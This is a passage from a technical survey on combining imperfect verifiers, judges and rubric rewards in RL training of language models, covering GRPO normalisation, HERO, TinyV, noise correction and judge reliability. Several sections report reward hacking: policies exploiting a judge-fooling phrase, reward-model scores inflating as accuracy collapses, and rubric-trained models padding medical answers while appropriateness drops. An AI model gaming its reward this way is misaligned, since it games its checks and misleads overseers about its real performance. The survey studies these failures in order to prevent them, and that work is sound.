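Requiring both verifiers to accept a response works well on hard prompts, where most responses are bad and false positives do the most damage. Requiring only one to accept works better once more than about 65% of responses are good. Averaging the two is a reasonable compromise. The probability from Bayes' rule is the best reward whatever the share of good responses, but computing it requires knowing that share and both verifiers' error rates.

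Shared errors can also change whether requiring both verifiers to accept a response has a higher J than requiring only one to accept it. If the errors are independent, the share of bad responses that both A and B accept is 6%. If that share is above 12%, requiring only one acceptance has the higher J. In the extreme case, A accepts every bad response that B accepts, and requiring both gives a J of 0.52, which is worse than using one verifier alone.

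These calculations hold the policy fixed, but the designs also differ in how easily a policy can exploit them. Suppose a certain phrase makes the judge accept any answer but has no effect on the checker. A policy that solves 10% of the problems gets about 0.1 per attempt without the phrase. If the reward is the average of the two verdicts, a wrong answer with the phrase gets 0.5, so training favours the phrase. If one acceptance is enough, that answer gets 1, and if both must accept, it gets 0.

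Some training algorithms are more sensitive to false positives than others, which strengthens the case for requiring both. Budianu and Bejar point out in *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, a Stanford student project, that the MaxRL algorithm gives rare successes extra weight. When only one of 16 responses succeeds, its weight is 15, so one wrongly accepted answer to a hard problem can dominate the update.

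### Why some reliability weights have no effect

A developer who distrusts a verifier on certain prompts might multiply its rewards there by 0.3. With GRPO this changes nothing. Rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 become 0.3, 0, 0, 0, and the advantages are still +1.73 and −0.58. For any positive weight $w$ and constant $b$,

$$\frac{(w r_i+b)-(w\bar r+b)}{w s}=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

A weight that is the same for every response in the group therefore cancels.

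The same cancellation can give a lightly weighted source full control of an update. Suppose the reward is 0.9 times the checker's verdict plus 0.1 times the judge's. If the checker rejects all four responses and the judge accepts one, the rewards are 0.1, 0, 0, 0, and the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58. The judge has only a tenth of the weight, but the advantages are the same as if it were the only source. This is most likely to happen on the hardest prompts, where the checker often rejects every response.

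To have an effect, the weight can multiply the advantage after standardisation. Alternatively, a developer can use Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by its standard deviation, so a weight of 0.3 really does make the update 30% as large. When there are several sources, a method called GDPO standardises each source's rewards separately before weighting them:

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\bar r_k}{s_k}$$

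In the example, the checker contributes nothing and the judge contributes 0.1 × 1.73 = 0.17 to the response it accepted. *JudgePanel* (2026) uses GDPO with fixed weights to train a judge on several rewards. It then standardises the weighted sums across the whole batch of prompts, which doesn't undo the weights.

Standardising each source separately can amplify noise. If a judge scores every response in a group between 7.9 and 8.1, standardisation gives those scores about the same spread as scores between 2 and 9, even if the differences are only random variation in the judge's scoring. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training frontier models for sovereign AI, describes a screen that compares, on a fixed sample of prompts, how much a judge's scores differ between responses with how much they vary because of the judge's own randomness. If the standard deviation is 0.5 between different responses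 and 1 between repeated scores of the same response, 80% of the variance within a group is noise. The report warns that passing the screen doesn't establish calibration, and a judge that consistently favours long answers would pass.

A developer can also decide whether to apply an update at all. In *Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a controller accepts a proposed update, appeals to a second verifier, or abstains. Appeals draw on a limited budget, and the controller abstains if the two verifiers disagree. The method uses a separate labelled sample to choose thresholds that keep the share of harmful updates below a target with high confidence. With Qwen3.5-0.8B on school maths problems and a target of 8%, the controller applied 41% of the proposed updates, and 7.0% of those pushed the policy in the wrong direction. Choosing the same number of updates at random would have given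 about 9.6%. This is a fairly small improvement for a method that discards more than half of the updates.

### Keeping the reward model within the checker's verdicts

When a checker gives every response in a group the same verdict, a reward model can still rank the responses, but a policy may learn to exploit the reward model's scores. In October 2025, *Hybrid Reinforcement*, by Leitian Tao and colleagues at Meta, introduced HERO, which combines the two.

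HERO separates the responses that the checker accepted from those it rejected, then rescales the reward model's scores within each set. Let $u$ run from 0 for the lowest score in a set to 1 for the highest. The reward is

$$\text{rejected: } -\alpha+2\alpha u, \qquad \text{accepted: } 1-\beta+2\beta u$$

With $\alpha=\beta=0.05$, rejected responses receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. A rejected response therefore can't outrank an accepted one, however high its reward model score.

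The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base. The first figure in each cell is average accuracy on four benchmarks whose answers are easy to check. The second is the average on two benchmarks whose answers are hard to check, which GPT-4o graded.

| Training problems | Reward model only | Checker only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4% / 54.6% | 58.3% / 57.1% | 62.0% / 66.3% |
| Hard to check | 55.1% / 53.7% | 47.4% / 54.2% | 56.8% / 56.5% |
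| Mixed | 55.1% / 54.0% | 56.1% / 58.9% | 58.8% / 64.1% |

HERO also had the best averages with a second model, OctoThinker-8B, by two to six points. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter version made little difference.

A weighted sum of the checker's and reward model's scores did about as well as the checker alone. Tao and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the checker. On HardVerify-Math, one of the two hard-to-check benchmarks, the sums reached 60.2 to 61.4%, compared with 61.0% for the checker alone and 73.2% for HERO. They argue that blending the scores breaks the link between reward and correctness. For example, suppose the reward model gives a wrong answer 6 and a right answer 3, while the checker correctly gives them 0 and 1. With equal weights and no rescaling, the wrong answer earns 3 and the right one 2.

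Because of the cancellation described above, HERO's confinement of reward model scores to a narrow range can help only in groups where the checker accepts some responses and rejects others. Suppose the checker rejects all four responses in a group and the reward model scores them 2, 4, 6 and 8. HERO's rewards run only from −0.05 to 0.05, but standard GRPO turns them into advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. A weighted sum produces exactly the same advantages, because under both methods only the reward model's scores distinguish the responses.

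HERO also gives each prompt a weight that rises with the spread of the reward model's scores. The published formula multiplies the reward by this weight, but standard GRPO would cancel the weight when it standardises rewards within each prompt. The paper calls the step "advantage reweighting", so the code may apply the weight after standardisation. Without the weight, HERO's accuracy on HardVerify-Math was 69.4%, still eight points above the best weighted sum. The weight appears to add 3.8 points, or about ten of the benchmark's 250 problems.

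Relying on the reward model for some groups is risky. When Tao and colleagues trained on hard-to-check problems with the reward model alone, the average reward-model score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero by step 150. The reward-model results in the table presumably come from before such a collapse. HERO relies on the remaining groups to penalise the policy if it learns to exploit the reward model.

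Gupta and Joshi describe a similar design that seems to have worked. They use a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps, only when every response to a prompt fails. This avoided the exploitation that occurred when that model supplied the whole reward.

### Checking the rejected answers again

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, so a second source can focus on the rejections. TinyV, from Xu and colleagues, is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that does this. When the checker rejects a response, TinyV receives the problem, the reference answer and the policy's answer. If it judges the two answers equivalent, the response earns full reward. Xu and colleagues trained it on 159,000 examples, half of them correct answers. Some came from real rejections, and others were variants written by a larger model.

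During training, the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of the policy's responses on average. Early on, it found no correct response for 50% of the prompts, while larger models acting as judges found none for 35%. The checker's mistakes had therefore erased the learning signal for 15% of all prompts.

Training with TinyV raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.2% to 60.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and lengthened each training step by only 6%. Most of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, which Xu and colleagues built from problems whose answers checkers often misjudge. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 58.6% to 68.7% on that benchmark. On the other three, the average rose by 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B, which did slightly worse on AMC, and by 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which did slightly worse on olympiad problems. A rule-based checker grades those three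 benchmarks, and training with TinyV puts less pressure on a policy to write answers in the form that such a checker recognises.

A cascade of this kind needs a second source that rarely accepts wrong answers. Of the two MATH-500 verifiers described earlier, the checker rejects 10.4% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, while the language model rejects 16.2% of correct answers and accepts 33.6% of wrong ones. If the language model reviews every answer the checker rejects and their errors are independent, the false-negative rate falls to 1.7%, but the false-positive rate rises from zero to 33.6%, so J drops from 0.90 to 0.65. For the cascade to raise J, a language model with the same 16.2% false-negative rate would have to accept fewer than 8.7% of wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's false-positive rate is unreported.

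A more accurate second source doesn't guarantee a much better policy. Gupta and Joshi report that a cascade from Huang and colleagues added 2.3 points but took 25.7% more training time. Another verifier, xVerify, was far more accurate than a rule-based checker on fixed answers, but using it as the reward instead of the checker added only 0.8 points.

### Correcting the update for known error rates

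A developer can estimate how often a verifier errs and adjust the training update, instead of overturning individual verdicts. The correction for noisy labels would replace each reward $r$ with $(r-f)/J$, where $f$ is the verifier's false positive rate and $J$ is its true positive rate minus $f$. The corrected reward averages 1 for good responses and 0 for bad ones. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) point out in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that this has no effect on GRPO, because the correction shifts and scales every reward in a group equally, and GRPO's normalization cancels such changes.

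Their method therefore changes the divisor too. The corrected rewards vary partly because some responses are better than others and partly because the verifier makes random errors. The method uses the error rates to estimate the variance due to errors, subtracts it, and divides by the remaining standard deviation. Suppose the false-positive rate is 20%, the false-negative rate is 10%, and the verifier accepts half of the group. The ordinary advantages are +1 and −1. The corrected rewards are 1.14 and −0.29, and errors account for 0.27 of their variance of 0.51. Dividing by the square root of the remaining 0.24 gives advantages of about +1.44 and −1.44 (leaving out a small adjustment for group size).

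The correction multiplies every advantage in the group by the same factor, so it strengthens the update without changing which responses training favours. With Dr. GRPO and one pair of error rates for all prompts, the factor is always 1/J. This has much the same effect as weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A useful test would compare the correction with an uncorrected run that used a weaker penalty.

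El Mansouri and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K with two existing reward models as verifiers. With Dr. GRPO, accuracy rose by 2.3 to 6.7 points across four combinations of policy and reward model. The gains on programming problems were 0.1 and 1.5 points. The table gives results for GRPO, with Qwen3-0.6B as the policy.

| Reward model | No correction | Corrected rewards, ordinary divisor | Corrected rewards and divisor |
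|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| AceMath-7B | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

The first two columns should match, because by the paper's own algebra they describe the same training method. The fall from 76.5% to 72.8% must therefore come from chance or from some detail of the implementation, although the paper takes it as evidence that correcting the rewards alone makes results worse. This 3.7-point difference is larger than either gain from the full correction.

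The error rates may also be wrong. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated them on a fifth of the training problems, and made the wrong answers for this test by altering the numbers in correct ones. The AceMath reward model accepted only 2.0% of these. Tao and colleagues tested the same reward model on answers that models had written to hard-to-check problems. It accepted 18% of the wrong answers, even at a threshold that rejected 38% of the correct ones. The tasks differ, but altered numbers are probably easier to spot than the mistakes a policy makes.

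Cai and colleagues developed two corrections. The backward correction adjusts the reward using both error rates, and its updates become noisy as J shrinks. The forward correction changes how much accepted and rejected responses count in the update and needs only the false-negative rate. Gupta and Joshi explain that both corrections come after GRPO's standardisation, which would otherwise cancel them.

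Cai and colleagues estimate the checker's false-negative rate during training by sending about a tenth of its rejections to a small language model. Suppose the checker accepts 600 of 1,000 responses and rejects 400. If the small model reviews 40 of the rejected responses and judges 10 correct, about 100 of the 400 are probably correct. Assuming the 600 acceptances are right, the checker has missed about 100 of 700 correct responses, or 14%. This takes less compute than TinyV's review of every rejection, but it doesn't identify most of the correct responses the checker missed.

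Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker rejected correct answers because of their format. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

The corrections fail when errors depend on the question. Zhu and Kang tried the forward correction on BIRD, the database-query dataset with many wrong reference answers. Models trained with it were 5.1 to 16.3% less accurate than models trained on corrected data. The correction didn't consistently improve on ordinary GRPO, and it did significantly worse with GPT-OSS-120B. It relies on an average error rate, which doesn't identify which reference answers are wrong. When a question's reference answer is wrong, training still favours the wrong query after the correction. When Gupta and Joshi completed their survey, nobody had tested either group's corrections against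 exploitable false positives.

### Taking the lowest score of an ensemble

Before verifiers became common, researchers tried to prevent exploitation by combining several reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues trained a policy on the lowest score from an ensemble, or on the average score minus a penalty for disagreement between the models. Both reduced exploitation compared with a single reward model.

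Using the lowest score also penalizes disagreement between the models. If five models' errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the lowest score is on average $1.16\sigma$ below the mean. An unusual response that only some models overrate therefore loses its advantage. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the average penalty shrinks to $0.37\sigma$, and an error that all five models share remains in the lowest score in full.

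*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced exploitation but didn't eliminate it, because the policy could still find responses that every member overrated. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning.

Later work tried to get the benefits of several reward models with less compute. WARM, a 2024 method from Ramé and colleagues, averages the parameters of several reward models into one, which takes no more compute to run than any one of them. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly replaced reward models with verifiers. Panels of judges have brought back the problem of correlated errors.

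### What do developers disclose?

Few developers publish the weights they use to mix rewards. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model is a partial exception, disclosing that the reward in one training stage was the direct sum of an accuracy score and a score for keeping to one language. Such a sum reflects how much each goal matters but doesn't account for how reliable each source is. *Thomson* lists the rewards for each training stage and divides the work by task. Programs check outcomes wherever they can and judges assess open-ended qualities, which avoids having to weigh a judge against a checker on the same question.

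It is hard to find published tests of training a policy on a panel of judges weighted by estimated reliability, although this seems an obvious next step. Gupta and Joshi, whose search ran to September 2026, list judge aggregation as untested in reinforcement learning. *JudgePanel* fixes the weights in its GDPO formula in advance, and *Audit-First VAPO* uses thresholds to decide whether to apply an update, without estimating a weight for each judge.

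## How should rubric criteria be combined when some can be checked better than others?

When a reward combines a checker and a judge, both usually assess whether the response is correct. Rubric criteria cover different properties of the response, and a judge may be almost perfectly accurate on some criteria and barely better than chance on others.

### The standard rubric reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use a weighted sum. Let $w_j$ be the weight of criterion $j$, and let $c_j$ be 1 if the judge finds that the response meets it and 0 otherwise. The reward is

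$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfall criteria, which a response meets by avoiding a particular mistake, have a weight of 0.9.

One of their medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 mEq, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, to avoid overcorrection. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with weights that add up to 5.3. A response that fails only the criterion on the recommended dose still earns 4.3, or 81% of the full reward.

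Alternatively, the judge can read the whole list at once, including the labels, and give the response a single score from 1 to 10. The judge then decides how to combine the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B both ways, and whole-list scoring did best overall. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with whole-list scoring reached 35.9%, compared with 31.7% when the judge had a reference answer but no rubric and 23.9% when it had neither. However, whole-list scoring gives developers no separate verdict on each criterion to audit or replace.

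The importance labels made little difference. In a separate comparison, the policy scored 37.2% with them and 38.8% without them.

### Importance weights and reliability weights

The formula weights each criterion by importance, but a criterion's influence also depends on how well the judge can check it. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's reward gain as the judge's average score for responses that meet it minus the average for those that don't. For yes-or-no verdicts, this is Youden's J. Meeting criterion $j$ therefore adds $w_jJ_j$ to the weighted sum on average, instead of $w_j$. An essential criterion with a J of 0.2 has less influence than an optional one that the judge always gets right.

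Suppose a rubric has one essential criterion, the right dose, and three optional ones, such as mentioning a follow-up blood test. The judge checks the optional criteria perfectly but accepts 70% of right doses and 50% of wrong ones. The table compares the average rewards for a short answer with only the right dose and a long answer with the wrong dose that meets all three optional criteria. The program in the last rows accepts 95% of right doses and 2% of wrong ones.

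| How the reward treats the dose | Right dose, no extras | Wrong dose, all extras |
|---|---|---|
| *Perfect judge* | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Unreliable judge | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Unreliable judge, weight lowered to 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| Program | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Unreliable judge, no reward unless it accepts the dose | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Program, no reward unless it accepts the dose | 0.50 | 0.02 |

A response with the right dose and all the extras would score highest in every row. But for a policy that often gets the dose wrong, adding the extras is probably easier to learn than giving the right dose.

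Lowering the weight makes the problem worse, because the dose already had too little influence. The log-odds rule gives an unreliable source less weight because other sources provide evidence on the same question, but the optional criteria provide no evidence about the dose. Reliability weights should therefore be used to combine several verdicts on whether a response meets a single criterion, and importance weights to combine the criteria.

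Replacing the judge's verdict with the probability that the dose is right gives the best estimate of the response's true score, but it has a similar drawback. If half of all doses are right, a right dose would add only 0.04 to the weighted sum on average, down from 0.20.

The program restores the intended order, but only by a small margin, because even a perfect judge would score the two answers almost equally under this rubric. Making the dose a condition for any reward widens the margin, but only if the check is reliable. With the unreliable judge, the long answer passes half the time and then receives the full reward.

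### Can a larger weight make up for a bad judge?

Since the dose has too little influence, a developer might raise its weight instead. A weight of 5 would restore its intended influence, because 5 × 0.2 = 1, but it would also give each of the judge's mistakes five times as large an effect.

Fan and colleagues tested a similar correction. They used the true labels to calculate each criterion's gain, then rescaled the judge's scores to make the gains equal. With Mistral-7B giving graded scores, the share of prompts for which the total reward ranked all the responses correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Dividing by a small gain amplifies the noise in that criterion's scores. But they calculated the gains separately for each prompt, from only six responses in the second dataset, so some of the small gains may have been due to chance. Error rates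 from a larger sample might work better.

Their own method limits how much any one criterion can contribute. For each prompt, it divides the judge's scores into a low and a high cluster, takes the median of each, and clips all scores to the range between the two medians. Clipping increased the share of prompts ranked correctly by 0.5 to 5.1 points over the raw scores. Training Mistral-7B to write with the clipped scores as the reward raised its result on a writing benchmark from 43.3 to 52.2, compared with 45.8 for the raw scores. The training experiment didn't include yes-or-no verdicts, the usual choice for rubric rewards.

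Fan and colleagues also conclude that official importance weights are unreliable, because the weights lowered ranking accuracy in four of ten settings. But these experiments don't test importance fairly, because the correct ranking depends only on how many criteria each response meets. There is therefore no reason to expect that giving some criteria more weight would help.

### Using programs for some criteria

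*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the last two remedies to train a model that answers questions about images. For about 61% of the criteria, a language model extracts a value from the response, such as a time or a number, and a program compares it with the target. A language model judges the remaining criteria directly and can give full, half or no credit. The response earns nothing if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more.

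The extractor never receives the target value, because it might otherwise copy the target instead of reading the response. For a similar reason, neither the extractor nor the judge receives the image. A judge that can work out the answer from the image may credit a response that never gave it.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on three datasets. Its average over 15 benchmarks rose from 73.5 to between 77.7 and 78.2. Rewarding only the final answer raised it to between 76.4 and 77.4. The two methods differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the programs or the condition on essential criteria contributed.

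A separate audit tested the programs on 1,000 deliberately bad responses. The programs lowered the false-positive rate from 15.1% to 11.5% on responses that never gave a final answer, and from 21.2% to 18.0% on responses designed to fool the reward model. Accuracy on ordinary responses barely changed.

These gains are modest because a program can only check the value that the language model extracts. On wrong but plausible responses, the false-positive rate was 3.2% for criteria checked by program and 8.7% for criteria the model judged directly. On responses designed to fool the model, the rate was higher for the program-checked criteria, at 21.4% compared with 13.7%. The two groups contain different criteria, but the reversal suggests that an adversarial response can cause the extractor to output a value that the response did not give.

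### When easy criteria compensate for a missed one

A weighted sum lets a response make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures how this affects medical answers. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with a standard rubric reward, then used a language model to give its HealthBench answers two scores. Coverage is the score on each conversation's own detailed criteria, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or hard to find in the text.

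Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 during training, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained policy answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

The researchers could see this incentive before training. When they edited the untrained model's answers, naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

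The ProRubric method sorts a rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. A response receives a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria, and the policy meets two of them independently, each with probability $p$. Meeting the remaining criterion then adds an average of $p^2$ of the group's weight, whereas it would always add one third under the ordinary sum. This share rises from 4% when $p$ is 0.2 to 81% when $p$ is 0.9, so the policy gains little from meeting an isolated easy criterion but has a strong incentive to complete a group when it usually meets the other criteria. ProRubric also gives each group a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit.

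| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| *Untrained model* | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, whole list scored at once | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

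Changing the weights or shortening the answers hardly helped, but every alternative to adding up separate criteria improved the results. Whole-list scoring did as well as ProRubric here without any grouping, which fits the earlier result from Gunjal and colleagues. It did less well in science, where ProRubric recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness and the simpler alternatives recovered at most 3.2. Giving partial credit for a group worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit. With a single group, all the responses in about two-thirds of the sampled sets received the same reward, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from. A strict condition on essential criteria could cause the same problem on hard prompts.

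None of these rewards kept appropriateness at the untrained model's level. Supervised fine-tuning on example responses from the same rubric dataset produced the highest appropriateness score in the experiments, 66.3. That model had about the same coverage as ProRubric but lost 5.7 points on medical exam questions.

### Weak judges, strong judges and incomplete rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates the judge's mistakes from flaws in the rubric. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 provided the reference verdicts.

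On medical criteria, the weak judge agreed with the panel 82.9% of the time, with 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. These figures add up to 100%, so the last two must be shares of *all* verdicts, although the paper calls them rates. The earlier table of audits also treats them as rates, so its values of J, 0.83 for medicine and 0.76 for science, are too high. If responses meet 30% of the criteria, for example, J is about 0.63 for medicine and 0.57 for science.

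Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated what share of them, by weight, the whole panel rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rewards give clearer evidence than the rising share that the policy was finding more of the judge's mistakes. The share would also rise if real improvements became rarer. With the weak judge, the training reward kept climbing while the panel's reward levelled off. The medical policy trained with that judge peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

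The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but both judges made the same kinds in similar proportions. In 36% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion, such as one of two required facts. In 35%, the judge credited something that the response had only implied or hadn't supported. In the other 29%, the judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. Criteria that each ask for one explicit fact would probably prevent some of these errors, but a longer list of small criteria gives the policy more chances to compensate for an important failure.

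A better judge didn't prevent the second problem. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward including content. About 90% of their weight went to criteria for whether a response contains something, and only 9% to criteria that require the judge to check whether the response is true or look for something unwanted. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. Even a judge that applies such a rubric perfectly will reward a long answer with a false claim if no criterion covers that claim.

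Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline to criteria missing from the rubrics, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of it to the weighted sum. Both seem to contribute. ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost under the weighted sum, and missing criteria could explain much of the remaining 17.3.

### Deciding whether to trust the rubric

A judge can also be less accurate with a bad rubric than with none. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) had small language models write rubrics for comparing two responses, then had GPT-5 rate the rubrics, partly on how well each one distinguished the preferred response. Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge was 61.0% without a rubric, 74.7% with a highly rated one and 49.3% with a poorly rated one.

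C2 trains the judge to tell helpful rubrics from misleading ones. For each preference pair, the untrained model writes 16 rubrics. C2 keeps the one that moves the model's verdict most strongly towards the known preference and the one that moves it most strongly away. The judge learns to label the first helpful and the second misleading, and a separate copy of the model learns to write rubrics like the first. After training, the judge labels each new rubric before giving its verdict. If the label is "misleading", the judge compares the responses again without the rubric.

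When the share of highly rated rubrics fell from 90% to 10%, an ordinary judge's accuracy dropped from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell only from 76% to 70%. With a weaker model, Tulu3-8B, C2 did slightly worse than the ordinary judge when most rubrics were good, possibly because it rejected useful ones.

C2 accepts or rejects a whole rubric, so it can't drop one bad criterion and keep the rest. Kawabata and Sugawara tested it on preference pairs and used its choices for DPO. They didn't test it as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a policy might learn to exploit the judge's decision about which rubrics to trust.

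### Is a cheap judge good enough?

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, asked whether a judge's accuracy predicts how well a policy trained with it performs. They screened 52 models as judges and chose 12 for training experiments on health, law and finance tasks. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on the health tasks, and only the 8-billion-parameter model on law and finance. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 provided the reference verdicts and scored the trained policies.

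The table shows some of the results on a mix of hard and easier HealthBench tasks. Agreement is the F1 score between the training judge and the reference judges. The other columns show the trained policies' scores out of 100.

| Training judge | Agreement | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 42 | 41 | 33 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.81 | 37 | 36 | 26 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.75 | 42 | 38 | 29 |
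| Gemma 4 26B | 0.74 | 45 | 39 | 32 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.74 | 11 | 13 | 11 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 46 | – | – |
| LFM2 24B | 0.53 | 34 | 17 | 3 |
| *Untrained policy* | – | 33 | 38 | 29 |

Agreement with the references helps identify very poor judges but doesn't rank the others well. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the references more often than Grok 4.20 did, yet the 8B policy trained with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge scored nine points lower than the one trained with Grok 4.20. One reason may be that F1 counts every criterion equally, whereas GRPO depends on whether the weighted total correctly ranks responses to the same prompt.

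Some cheap judges did very well. Grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks cost about $133 with Claude Opus 4.6, $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $0.08 with GPT-OSS-20B. Most of the difference comes from the price per token, though Claude also graded one criterion at a time while the others graded up to three. Averaged over all the tasks, the 8B policy trained with Gemma 4 26B scored one point below the best result from any judge. Choosing the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy lowered the score by 2.7 points on average, but by 6.2 points on the HealthBench tasks in the table, where this choice produced less than half of the available improvement.

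Some judges also led to clear failures. With LFM2 24B, the 1.7B policy's responses shrank to about one token. Qwen3 8B had almost the same agreement as Qwen3 235B, but every policy trained with it ended far below its starting point, and Plesner and colleagues couldn't determine why. Training generally failed more often with smaller policies. On these mixed tasks, five of the eight judges tested with the 4B policy left it no better than before training, as did eight of the eleven tested with the 1.7B policy. Most of those judges did produce gains on the hard tasks alone.

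The paper's full title adds that post-training "is robust to erroneous rewards", which goes well beyond the experimental evidence that some inexpensive judges can match the best judges tested. Plesner and colleagues are more careful in the text, warning that judges aren't interchangeable. They picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing the training results, so a developer with a new task couldn't have known to choose it. They never trained a policy with one of the expensive reference judges, so nobody knows how much better it would have done. They also ran no controlled repeats to measure the effect of chance.

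They also did not test for exploitation. On the law and finance tasks, average response length grew from around 2,000 tokens to almost 4,900, close to the limit of 5,000, whichever judge they used. The final scores are also rubric scores. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, rubric scores on HealthBench rose while the answers became less appropriate, so a judge good enough to raise them may still be making the answers worse.

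## How far can a few trusted labels correct many untrusted ones?

A developer who trains with a cheap judge can often afford a few hundred labels from experts as well. These trusted labels are too few to replace the judge's, but the developer can use them to decide between rival explanations of the untrusted labels, measure how often each source errs, correct a source's average bias, or train the policy directly. All of these uses depend on the trusted labels being right, which experts can't guarantee.

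Deciding between two explanations takes very few labels. The verdicts of the three judges discussed earlier fitted accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% exactly as well as 10%, 20% and 30%, but five trusted labels are enough to choose between them. If the first set is correct, judge A agrees with at least three of the five labels 99% of the time. Measuring A's accuracy to within three percentage points takes about 380 labels.

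Even several hundred trusted labels can miss the errors that do the most damage in reinforcement learning. Suppose 1% of the policy's responses contain a phrase that makes the judge accept anything. A random sample of 200 responses would contain two of these on average, and would have a 13% chance of containing none. The flaw would barely change the judge's measured error rates, but training could spread the phrase to nearly every response.

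### Choosing from a short list of answers

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2017), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, studied datasets in which only a share $\alpha$ of the data comes from the distribution of interest and an adversary may have chosen the rest. When $\alpha$ is below one half, no method can guarantee the right answer. For example, if four equally large groups of annotators each follow a different rule consistently, the data support all four rules equally well.

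Under suitable conditions, an algorithm can still use the data to produce a list of candidate answers, at least one of which is accurate. The length of the list depends on $\alpha$ rather than on the size of the dataset. We can then use a small set of trusted labels to choose from the list. Suppose the list contains four rules, and the right one matches trusted labels 90% of the time while the other three match 60% of the time. Choosing the rule that matches the most labels in a set of 30 will find the right one in roughly 99% of cases, even though 30 labels would usually be far too few to learn the rule from scratch.

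Using a few trusted labels to choose among untrusted ones works only if some of the untrusted ones are good. If every untrusted annotator makes the same mistake on some kind of prompt, the right answer isn't among their answers, and the trusted labels can only help us pick the least bad one.

### Measuring the errors and correcting the loss

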